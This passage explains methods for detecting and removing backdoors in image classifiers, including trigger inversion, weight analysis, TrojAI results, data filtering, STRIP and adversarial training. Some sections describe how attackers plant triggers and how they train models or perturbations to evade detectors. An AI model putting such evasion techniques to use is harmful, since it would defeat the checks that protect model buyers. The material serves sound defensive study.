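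Stopping early risks discarding the target class. Reese and colleagues give the example of a TrojAI model whose target class had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm, developed in the same programme by a team at Purdue University, avoids discarding classes for good. It works on one class at a time and favours those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but occasionally picks another at random. It reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with older methods.

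### What a search for small patches misses

The size test works poorly when the trigger covers the whole picture. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of a reflection, which may look natural but changes many pixels. Even if the search reconstructs it correctly, the mask is too large to seem suspicious. The paper also shows the reverse problem, in which Neural Cleanse found a universal perturbation that acted as a nearly perfect trigger for a class nobody had poisoned.

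*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two CIFAR-10 models with faint triggers, and 1.32 for a clean model. All three are below the cut-off. Lowering it to 1.5 would catch the model at 1.65, but any cut-off low enough to catch the one at 0.81 would also flag the clean model.

The basic search can miss a trigger that works on only one source class, because it looks for a pattern that changes images from every other class into the target class. The defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but 43 kinds of traffic sign make 1,806 pairs. The outlier test also assumes that most classes are not targets. Gu and colleagues' trigger that turns each digit into the next one violates both assumptions, since every class is a target and the trigger sends images to it from only one other class.

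An attacker can also make a backdoor depend on several cues at once. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision transformer for ImageNet that responds when at least two of three cues appear together. Neural Cleanse found large, dense patterns that worked for arbitrary classes, and its ranking of classes no longer identified the target. The test covered only 100 of the 1,000 classes to save computation, and the researchers made sure the target was among them. A defender who chose 100 classes at random would miss the target nine times in ten.

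*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that the method's results became unstable as the trigger's size, shape or pattern varied, and that the search needed careful tuning for each dataset and model. A researcher who planted the trigger can do this tuning, but a buyer can't check whether it has worked.

Neural Cleanse nevertheless remains a standard test for new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses it with 300 optimisation steps per class and an added penalty on scattered masks. Evading it is weak evidence that an attack is hard to detect, because researchers have known about these gaps for years.

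### Searching for other kinds of trigger

Later methods don't assume the trigger is a patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), point out that a search for one fixed pattern in the image can't find a trigger that changes the picture's style. They look instead at activations inside the network. Triggered images of different classes share a particular combination of activations, so they lie on a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of activations. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for a trigger while limiting both the change to the image and the activations it may produce. According to Reese and colleagues, it detected backdoored models with 93 per cent accuracy in tests that included patches and WaNet's warps. This fits the evidence that a single direction inside a network often carries the trigger's effect.

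UNICORN, the 2023 method that separates trigger-sensitive activations from the rest, also searches for a transformation that converts the image into another form, such as a list of spatial frequencies. It applies the pattern to the converted image, then converts the result back into pixels. Across eight attacks, the recovered triggers worked 95.6 per cent of the time on average.

That figure shows that the search can imitate many kinds of trigger, but not how well UNICORN tells backdoored models from clean ones. Tao and colleagues also searched for several kinds of trigger and found effective ones in every clean model they examined. The more kinds of trigger a search allows, the more natural triggers it is likely to find, so a flexible search needs a good way to discard them.

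Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue team, is designed to distinguish natural triggers from injected ones by comparing the recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a trigger makes the network classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal units for which swapping the activations of cat and dog pictures also swaps their labels. It then finds the corresponding set for cat pictures with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural, because it uses the same features that normally distinguish dogs from cats.

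Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17 to 41 per cent. Ex-Ray could still miss a planted trigger that relies on the same features the model uses to recognise genuine images of the target class. Some vision transformers seem to contain such triggers, since removing the trigger direction also destroyed their ability to recognise those images.

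### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running any images through it. One of the simplest versions, from a TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego, adds up the final layer's weights for each class. In most common networks, the features that reach this layer are never negative, so positive weights can only raise a class's score. A backdoored model has to assign triggered images of any object to the target class, so that class tends to have unusually large positive weights. A statistical test then checks whether the largest total is an outlier.

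The test in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, from March 2026, applies a similar idea to the early layers. In the final layer, each class has a list of weights, cᵢ, that determines which features count as evidence for it. In a clean model, the early blocks shouldn't write much directly in these directions, because they haven't yet worked out what the picture shows. A backdoor may create a shortcut. The method therefore multiplies cᵢ by the output weights W of the first few layers and adds up every value of |cᵢᵀW| that exceeds a threshold t. This gives a score for each class, and the final measure is

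Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / max(standard deviation of the other scores, t)

The test flags a model as suspicious if Z exceeds 3. It takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It clearly identified models backdoored with WaNet's warps or BPP's reduced colours, but results for SSBA's faint patterns were often borderline, and it didn't work for patch triggers.

Karayalçin and colleagues had already found that networks pass on faint triggers earlier than patches, which would explain the difference. The method therefore covers some triggers that patch searches miss. But they present results for many combinations of thresholds and numbers of layers, and a defender would have to choose one without knowing which attack to expect.

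In other forms of weight analysis, the defender collects hundreds of models known to be clean or backdoored and trains a much simpler model to tell them apart. The simpler model may use individual weights or summary figures for each layer, such as the average and largest weights. One TrojAI method keeps the 1,000 most informative weights and gives each a positive or negative importance. If all the models started from the same public network, the defender can subtract that network's weights and examine only the changes.

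Comparing individual weights is harder when the models started from different random values, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Unit 12 in one network may have the same function as unit 200 in another. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them removes this problem but discards their positions.

Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers trained from random weights, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that recognised traffic signs. It did not improve the AUC for the TrojAI traffic-sign models of September 2022, probably because their common starting point had already kept the units in the same order.

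Weight analysis is fast once the detector has been trained, but it gives only a probability, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the detector responded to a backdoor or just to an unfamiliar training method. By contrast, a buyer who rejects a model because of trigger inversion can show the supplier a patch that makes the model misclassify images. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to select suspicious models and trigger inversion to confirm the suspicion.

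### Can people find the trigger with interpretability tools?

Interpretability tools are meant to show what a network responds to. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested whether such tools reveal backdoors by planting 12 triggers of three kinds in an ImageNet model. Sixteen of the tools highlighted the parts of a picture that influenced the model's decision, but they often failed to highlight the trigger even when the picture contained it.

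Highlighting tools have a more basic limitation, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered pictures to give them. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested seven tools that generate pictures from the network itself. These tools are similar to trigger inversion, but a person, rather than an outlier test, judges the result. A 2024 competition for better tools produced a new record on the same triggers, but its organisers concluded that helping people identify them reliably was still difficult.

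Automatic detectors can also use a network's internal structure. One TrojAI team studied which units in different layers became active together. Backdoored networks had a strong connection between early and late layers that clean ones lacked, and the team used this difference as a warning sign. The finding supports the idea of a shortcut, although an unusual connection doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like.

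### How TrojAI tested detectors

Developers can easily overestimate how well a detector works if they tune it on the same backdoors they use to test it. TrojAI, which began work in 2020, tried to prevent this. Its organisers trained 19,264 models for tasks involving images, text, software security and simulated agents, and about half contained a backdoor. Nearly 6,500 of the models were image classifiers for the detection rounds.

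In each round, the teams received some labelled models for development and then submitted their detectors as software. The organisers ran these on hidden models, using a machine without an internet connection, so the teams could not examine those models by hand. The organisers used a second hidden set to check whether a team had adapted its detector to the test through repeated submissions. Later rounds supplied fewer development models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

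The organisers used adversarial training in other rounds to make planted triggers stand out, but not in the second round. Reese and colleagues report that natural triggers were common in models without this training and caused many false alarms. In a later round on object detection, where every model had some adversarial training, varying its strength changed the detectors' accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points.

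The table shows the highest AUC that they report for each method in the image rounds. A dash means that they give no figure.

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classification | 0.91 | – |
| August 2020 | Classification | 0.91 | – |
| December 2020 | Classification | 0.92 | – |
| February 2021 | Classification | 0.93 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
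| September 2022 | Classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |

These are the best entries, and others did much worse. In the first round of 2021, for example, another team's inversion method reached only 0.61. Even an AUC of 0.93 allows many false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor, only about one in twelve flagged models will have one. In TrojAI, where half the models were backdoored, nine in ten flagged models would have one.

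Weight analysis depends heavily on familiar models, as the last two object-detection results show. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, which made it easier to learn what a clean model's weights look like. The February 2023 round used several datasets and more varied designs. The best weight-analysis score fell from 0.96 to 0.75, and the method based on 1,000 selected weights scored little better than chance. The trigger-inversion score fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

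Inversion had to be redesigned for object detectors, because the search must cover many boxes as well as many classes. Older scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's method, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds. It first selects the most suspicious pairs of classes, then concentrates on the boxes that respond most strongly. In a separate comparison on 594 TrojAI models, it was 94 per cent accurate, against 61 per cent for adapted versions of older methods.

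ODSCAN also couldn't separate triggers from adversarial patches by success rate alone. Patches on clean object detectors could succeed more than half the time, and the triggers it recovered from backdoored detectors often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, because the backdoor responded only to a very specific pattern. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each bounding box.

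### Which models were hard to judge

In September 2022, colour filters over the whole image turned out to be easier to detect than local triggers. Across 96 of the better detectors, accuracy was more than 20 per cent lower on backdoored models without such a filter than on those with one. Large, diffuse triggers are hard to detect for patch searches such as Neural Cleanse, but not for detectors in general. The 96 detectors came from six teams, including one that specialised in weight analysis, which doesn't depend on the trigger being small.

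In the same round, accuracy was 76 per cent for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87 per cent for the rest. Reese and colleagues also conclude that newer designs such as the vision transformer are harder to judge than ResNet-50, a convolutional network. All three teams for which they give separate figures did worse on the transformer than on ResNet-50, but two of them did worst on MobileNet, a small convolutional network.

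Other patterns were less stable. In February 2021, detectors did worse on models that were less accurate on triggered images, but in September 2022 the reverse was true. The 2021 analysis covered about 300 models out of roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings, and the detectors had changed between the rounds. Most detectors built for one of three early image rounds also did badly on the other two, although one team's later entries generalised better than its first.

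Larger models make both trigger inversion and weight analysis harder. Trigger inversion mainly becomes slower, since each search takes longer and there are often more classes. For weight analysis, the difficulty is that a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes. In a test with the same dataset and trigger, the accuracy of weight analysis fell as the models grew. Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into this trend, because a larger model also provides more features, so a detector needs more example models to learn which ones matter.

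### Attackers who know the test

Most of these tests used backdoors that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. In TrojAI's image rounds, the organisers planted triggers by poisoning the training data in the usual way. An attacker who controls the training can also train the model to lower the score that a detector uses to flag backdoored models.

Researchers have shown this for both main approaches. One TrojAI team trained backdoors that gradient-based searches are less likely to find, without making the trigger less effective. *BELT* shows that even old attacks can be modified to evade recent defences. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker with full control over training could get round their weight test fairly easily. Such an attacker can also run a published detector before delivering the model and start again if it flags the model. Someone who only contributes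 pictures to a public dataset has much less control over the result, so passing these tests is more reassuring when the buyer trusts whoever ran the training.

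## How can individual manipulated images be caught?

Tests of a whole model can miss a backdoor, so a defender can also examine individual images. Before training, the defender can search the training set for poisoned images and discard them. This helps only against poisoning, because making adversarial examples doesn't involve changing the training data. Once the model is in use, the defender can check each incoming image for triggers, adversarial perturbations or both.

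### Finding poisoned pictures in the training set

A network that has learned a backdoor gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but for different reasons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for this difference in the network's activations.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
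2. Run every training picture through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the pictures by the label the network gives them, and compress each picture's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Within each label, split the pictures into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each picture to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

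The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster, then use it to classify the pictures left out. The network mostly gives clean pictures their existing label and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. The score is the number of pictures that keep their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. A quicker measure of how well two clusters fit the data was less reliable, because some poisoned classes scored no higher than clean ones.

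When 10 per cent of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering put 99.97 per cent of the pictures in the right cluster, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, but the researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor there with 10 per cent poisoning or less, so they tested it only at higher rates.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from the network's internal representation R(x) of each picture, but they rank the pictures instead of splitting them. For each class, they subtract the average representation R̄ and find the direction v along which the pictures vary most. Each picture then gets an outlier score

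τ = ( (R(x) − R̄) · v )²

which is large if the picture lies far out along that direction. The defender estimates how many pictures an attacker could have added, removes one and a half times that many from the top of the ranking in every class, and trains again from scratch.

The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 main experiments, it removed every poisoned picture. In the worst, 57 of 250 remained. Once retrained, the networks responded to the trigger about as rarely as a network that had never been trained on it, with differences of less than one percentage point. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, whose greater variety could have hidden the poisoned pictures.

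### When the filters fail

A short calculation shows what both filters depend on. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and Δ the difference between the average representations of poisoned and clean pictures. The poison then adds

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance of the class along Δ. If this is large compared with the natural variation, the direction v points towards the poison. The same quantity measures how much k-means gains by giving the poisoned pictures a cluster of their own. Both filters should therefore weaken when there are few poisoned pictures or when those pictures resemble the target class.

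Tran and colleagues prove that their ranking separates the two groups if ‖Δ‖², the squared distance between the groups' averages, is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the fraction of pictures that are poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the natural variance in any direction. At 5 per cent poisoning, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With five poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000, the number Feng and colleagues needed in 2026, the distance rises to about 77σ. The filter may also work at shorter distances, but without a guarantee.

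Poisoned pictures that resemble the target class were already hard to detect in 2019. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* tested the spectral signatures filter on its own clean-label attack, with 100 poisoned pictures among 800. The researchers told the filter which class to search and let it flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned pictures, and in its best case it found almost half. The researchers attribute this to how close the poisoned and genuine pictures are to each other inside the network.

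A subtle trigger can have the same effect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean pictures poorly separated. Activation clustering also failed in Tao and colleagues' tests on pictures carrying natural triggers. Many sets of only clean pictures looked more suspicious than sets that mixed clean and triggered pictures, as one would expect if natural triggers consist of ordinary features.

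### Blending pictures at run time

STRIP tests an input at run time by overlaying it with other pictures. It exploits the trigger's main strength, which is that it works whatever else the picture shows. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, illustrate this with a digit classifier that labels anything with a small square in the corner as a 7. They blend a clean 8 in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predicted digit changes from blend to blend. When they add the square to the same 8 and repeat the blending, the classifier predicts 7 every time.

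The test measures this stability with entropy. For N blended pictures x₁ to x_N, it computes

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pᵢ(xₙ) log₂ pᵢ(xₙ)

where pᵢ(xₙ) is the probability the model gives to class i. If the model gives the 7 a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. If it hesitates equally between two digits, the entropy is 1 bit, and between all ten it is 3.3 bits. Strictly, H measures how unsure the model is about each blend rather than how much the labels differ, but a blend of two clean pictures usually leaves it unsure.

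The defender computes H for some clean pictures, sets a cut-off that rejects 1 per cent of them, and flags any incoming picture whose H is below it. At this setting, STRIP missed fewer than 1 per cent of triggered pictures overall in tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. It needs only the model's outputs and also works when the trigger is large.

Faint triggers are harder to detect with STRIP, because blending weakens them further. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, reproduced STRIP and tested it on triggers at reduced strength. It caught 96.3 per cent of triggered pictures at half strength on CIFAR-10, 74.0 per cent at one-fifth strength on traffic signs, and 63.4 per cent at 15 per cent strength on pictures of clothing. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and the datasets differed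 as well as the strengths, but detection fell as the triggers got fainter, as one would expect. STRIP should also struggle with triggers that work on only one source class, or that make the model read each digit as the next one, because the label still depends on the rest of the picture.

### Why adversarial perturbations behave the opposite way

Blending usually destroys an adversarial example. PGD computes its perturbation for one picture and often stops soon after the label changes. An equal blend with a second picture halves the perturbation and moves the image far from the point where the attacker computed the gradients. The model's prediction then varies as it would for a clean picture, so STRIP does not flag the image. Blending also halves the strength of a planted trigger, but the network has learned to respond to the trigger against many backgrounds.

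Detectors of adversarial examples therefore often look for labels that change too easily. One method, feature squeezing, reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture, then checks whether the model's confidence has shifted. Another adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common label. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tried both on triggered pictures and found that neither worked, because the noise and the squeezing hardly affected the trigger. Compression, which also removes fine detail, did little against the sunglasses that Wenger and colleagues used as a trigger.

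The contrast is weaker for universal perturbations and adversarial patches. An attacker optimises these over many pictures, so they should survive blending better than a perturbation made for one image, and STRIP might wrongly flag an effective patch as a planted trigger.

### Attacking a picture to see how it reacts

A defender can also use adversarial perturbations to detect triggered pictures. Xue and colleagues compute one universal perturbation from 300 clean pictures and add it to every picture they want to check. The model's prediction should change if the picture is clean and remain the target class if it contains a trigger. The check needs only two predictions per picture and works on training sets as well as at run time. In their main tests, it caught between 99.6 and 99.9 per cent of triggered pictures, but it also wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent of clean clothing pictures, 10.2 per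 cent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.2 per cent of clean traffic signs.

The false alarms are the clean pictures whose label the perturbation fails to change. Universal perturbations tend to push pictures into a few dominant classes, so these may be pictures that already belong to one of them. If one class dominated, about a tenth of the pictures in a ten-class set and roughly one in 43 traffic signs would be false alarms, which is not far from the observed rates.

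Perturbations made separately for each picture worked much worse in this test, with detection rates as low as 65.2 per cent. Each one is computed to move the model away from the label it currently gives. For a triggered picture, that label is the target class, so the perturbation works against the trigger itself.

*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by counting how many steps PGD takes to change a picture's label, instead of checking whether the label stays the same. The defence trains a network on the poisoned data, then runs PGD on every training picture. Pictures with a trigger generally take more steps. Their new label was the true one at least 40 per cent of the time in each of six attacks on CIFAR-10, so the defence keeps the suspicious pictures and gives them the label that PGD produced.

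Because the defender doesn't know how many pictures are poisoned, the method starts by treating the top 20 per cent of the ranking as suspicious, retrains briefly, and lowers the share in steps of two percentage points until accuracy on clean pictures is no longer reduced. With 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it caught on average 98.35 per cent of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent of the clean ones. In a training set of 50,000, it would miss about 80 poisoned pictures and relabel about 600 clean ones. In the same comparison, a filter based on neural activations caught 99.8 per cent of BadNets pictures but only 21.1 per cent of those with a faint wave pattern.

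After retraining, the average attack success rate fell from 99.73 to 0.33 per cent, and clean accuracy from 87.0 to 85.3 per cent. The defence was weaker at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, because the model had learned the trigger less firmly and poisoned and clean pictures were harder to tell apart. The smallest share the method tries is 2 per cent, so if the attacker had altered only a handful of pictures, it would relabel far more clean pictures than poisoned ones.

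### Detectors of adversarial examples on triggered pictures

Other detectors of adversarial examples may still catch triggers, even though noise and squeezing failed. Jin and colleagues tested four of them on backdoored models for digits, traffic signs and faces.

Model mutation adds random noise to the model's weights and counts how often the picture's predicted label changes. The activation-space method predicts a label from each layer separately and checks for sudden switches between layers. Kernel density estimation uses the last hidden layer to measure how far a picture lies from normal pictures with the same predicted label. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances to the nearest of these normal pictures in several layers.

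The table shows each detector's AUC on adversarial examples before the slash and on triggered pictures after it. One face model's trigger was a watermark spread across the picture, and the other's was a small square.

| Detector | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, watermark | Faces, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.925 / 0.965 |
| Activation space | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.945 / 0.949 |
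| Kernel density | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.808 / 0.996 |
| Local dimensionality | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.907 / 0.993 | 0.851 / 0.759 | 0.829 / 0.877 |

The researchers conclude that the methods detect triggered pictures more accurately than adversarial examples. That holds in ten of the 16 comparisons, but in five the methods detected adversarial examples more accurately, and three of those five involve the watermark. The detectors that measure distance from normal pictures detected the small squares very well and the diffuse trigger poorly.

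Model mutation adds noise to a model's weights and checks whether a picture's label changes. A little noise changes the labels of adversarial examples, which lie close to a class boundary, but not those of most normal pictures. With much more noise, normal pictures change labels while triggered ones tend to keep theirs. A defender who expects either attack therefore has to run both tests, looking for labels that change under light noise and labels that stay the same under heavy noise. Testing took up to 0.44 seconds per picture, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for an ordinary prediction.

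### Attackers who know about the detector

All the adversarial examples in that comparison came from a standard attack that wasn't designed to evade the detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already shown how misleading such a test can be. They attacked each of ten recent detectors from seven papers under three assumptions: that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, knows its design but not its weights, or knows everything about it.

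Six of the ten detectors did much worse than claimed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. This attacker used the usual method with a different loss, one that rewarded changes that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Attackers who didn't know a detector's weights could train a substitute and use that instead.

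One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested was a network trained to put adversarial examples in an extra class. On handwritten digits, it detected 98.5 per cent of the examples they had made for the unprotected model. When they attacked the protected model directly, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10 per cent larger on average. On CIFAR-10, the detector did poorly even before they attacked it directly, since catching 70 per cent of adversarial examples meant wrongly rejecting 40 per cent of normal pictures. Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples belonged only to the attacks in use at the time.

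A backdoor attacker has less freedom. They must choose the trigger before the model is deployed, and they can't recompute a physical trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, for each picture. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues argued that this made their filter hard to evade. An attacker who only supplies data would have to make poisoned pictures resemble the target class inside a network whose design and training settings they don't control. The attacker could instead add an adversarial perturbation to each picture at run time, but would then need access to the model and lose the convenience of a sticker. The results on hidden triggers a year later weaken the first part of this argument, although they concern spectral signatures rather than clustering.

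An attacker who controls training can adapt the model rather than the picture. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a backdoor trained so that STRIP's entropy values for triggered and clean pictures overlap, while the trigger still works. Reese and colleagues warn that adaptive backdoor attacks easily break heuristic defences, and call for methods with provable guarantees.

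An attacker who can learn enough about the detector already running can adapt adversarial examples to it, but an attacker planting a backdoor has to anticipate which detector the defender will use. Adding or changing a check after receiving the model may therefore help a defender against backdoors, though not much if everyone relies on the same few published checks.

### Removing the trigger from the picture

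A defender can try to clean a suspicious picture and classify it again instead of rejecting it. Researchers call this input purification. In the TrojAI programme, a Boston University team blurred the pictures or filtered out their finest detail, reasoning that triggers tend to be sharp, small-scale patterns. This suits patches, but a sepia tone or other smooth colour change would pass through such a filter almost intact.

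Another TrojAI team, Reese and colleagues at SRI, describe a small network that leaves the picture itself unchanged. It compares the picture's activations with those of 300 clean pictures, then either rejects the picture or corrects its activations. In a 2024 test on traffic-sign models, attacks still succeeded 20 per cent of the time with rejection and 7 per cent with correction. Backdoored models' accuracy on clean pictures was 84 per cent with rejection and 96 per cent with correction. The team had trained the network on 288 similar models, half of them with known patch triggers. The results got worse when the clean pictures came from a different kind of data.

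*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) presents a method that needs neither clean pictures nor access to the model's weights. It uses a general segmentation program to divide the picture into regions. It then paints over one region at a time to match its surroundings and has the model label the picture again. If the label changes, it marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it paints over all the marked regions of the original picture together and accepts the model's label for the result. It exempts regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture, because they probably show the main object or the background.

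Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 97.9 to 3.8 per cent and clean accuracy from 91.9 to 85.8 per cent. On a ten-class selection of ImageNet photographs, the success rate fell from 78.5 to 5.1 per cent and clean accuracy from 81.6 to 76.8 per cent. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, since painting over part of an ordinary object can also change its label. In the researchers' own runs, three older run-time defences left higher average success rates and lower clean accuracy on both sets.

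The method worked well against two separate patches in one picture, where 3.5 per cent of attacks still succeeded, and against a trigger split into several parts, where 2.0 per cent did. It worked least well against triggers that change from picture to picture, where 16.3 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

The tests don't fully support the claim in the title. The main comparison used triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, even for the attack listed as "blended". The larger size tested was 7 by 7, which is less than 5 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture. The tests didn't include a warp such as WaNet, which would be difficult to remove under the limit on region size because no small region contains it.

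The running time depends on how the defender fills in the regions. A simple fill takes about 0.02 seconds, while a diffusion model, which generates a realistic replacement, takes nearly six seconds. To save time, the program stores its results for regions it has already checked. After 1,000 pictures, it had to paint over only 10 per cent of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28 per cent on the ImageNet photographs. Storing results saves little time when triggers look different in every picture, because a new trigger rarely matches a stored one.

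## Does a defence against one attack protect against the other?

A defender can train the model to label manipulated pictures correctly instead of trying to catch each one. Researchers developed the standard method, adversarial training, to resist adversarial examples. It can also make a network learn a backdoor more or less readily, depending on the trigger.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that the perturbation budget allows:

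min_θ Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where each ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current weights, usually PGD. The outer minimisation is an ordinary training step on the pictures the attack produces. The trainer has to repeat the attack for every batch, because perturbations that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. With ten PGD steps, training takes roughly eleven times as many gradient computations as usual.

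The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, so many researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Its developers retested more than 50 defended models, and according to *Auto-ART* (2026), most of the published figures were more than 10 percentage points too high.

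RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives averages in per cent. Its last column is the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary network of the same or a related design.

| Benchmark | Budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
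|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per input | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per input | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per input | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

These averages include models from as early as 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6 per cent clean accuracy and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy, so faint perturbations still make it fail on about 18 per cent of all test pictures, which it would otherwise get right. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. That year, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best robust accuracy was barely above 70 per cent.

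### Why a sticker can become more effective

Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 can darken a white sticker pixel only from brightness 255 to 247. The sticker therefore stays visible in every perturbed copy of a triggered picture, and training does not teach the network to ignore it. TrojAI's polygon triggers also remained effective despite adversarial training.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can help a backdoor attacker. They used a deliberately weak attack, which put a small patch in the corner of some pictures of the target class and left the labels correct. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They report a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, which on ImageNet must mean 5 per cent of the target class, since one class makes up only about 0.1 per cent of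 the whole set.

The table shows their results in per cent, with ordinary training before the slash and adversarial training after it.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 / 98.8 | 0 / 93.4 | 17.2 / 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 79.3 | 0 / 48.9 | 64.1 / 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 / 55.5 | 0.1 / 18.4 | 3.9 / 65.4 |

After adversarial training, the attack also worked with fewer poisoned pictures or a smaller trigger. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1 per cent of the pictures gave a success rate of 15.2 per cent after ordinary training and 88.9 per cent after adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger and the original poisoning rate, the success rate was 31.1 per cent after ordinary training and 69.8 per cent after adversarial training.

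Weng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. An adversarially trained network relies more on robust features, and under this budget the sticker is a robust feature that predicts the target class very well. They also mapped which pixels influenced the output and found that the adversarially trained network responded more to shapes a person would recognise.

Turner and colleagues deliberately perturbed their poisoned pictures to make a network rely on the trigger. A defender who uses adversarial training unintentionally produces the same effect, because the inner attack makes the object in each poisoned picture harder to recognise but leaves the trigger sticker almost intact.

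One trigger, which removed the blue from a small region, is also robust when measured against the budget, because setting a bright blue value to zero changes it by far more than 8/255. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent. Weng and colleagues regard removing the blue as a non-robust change, so this trigger seemed to them to fit the explanation less well.

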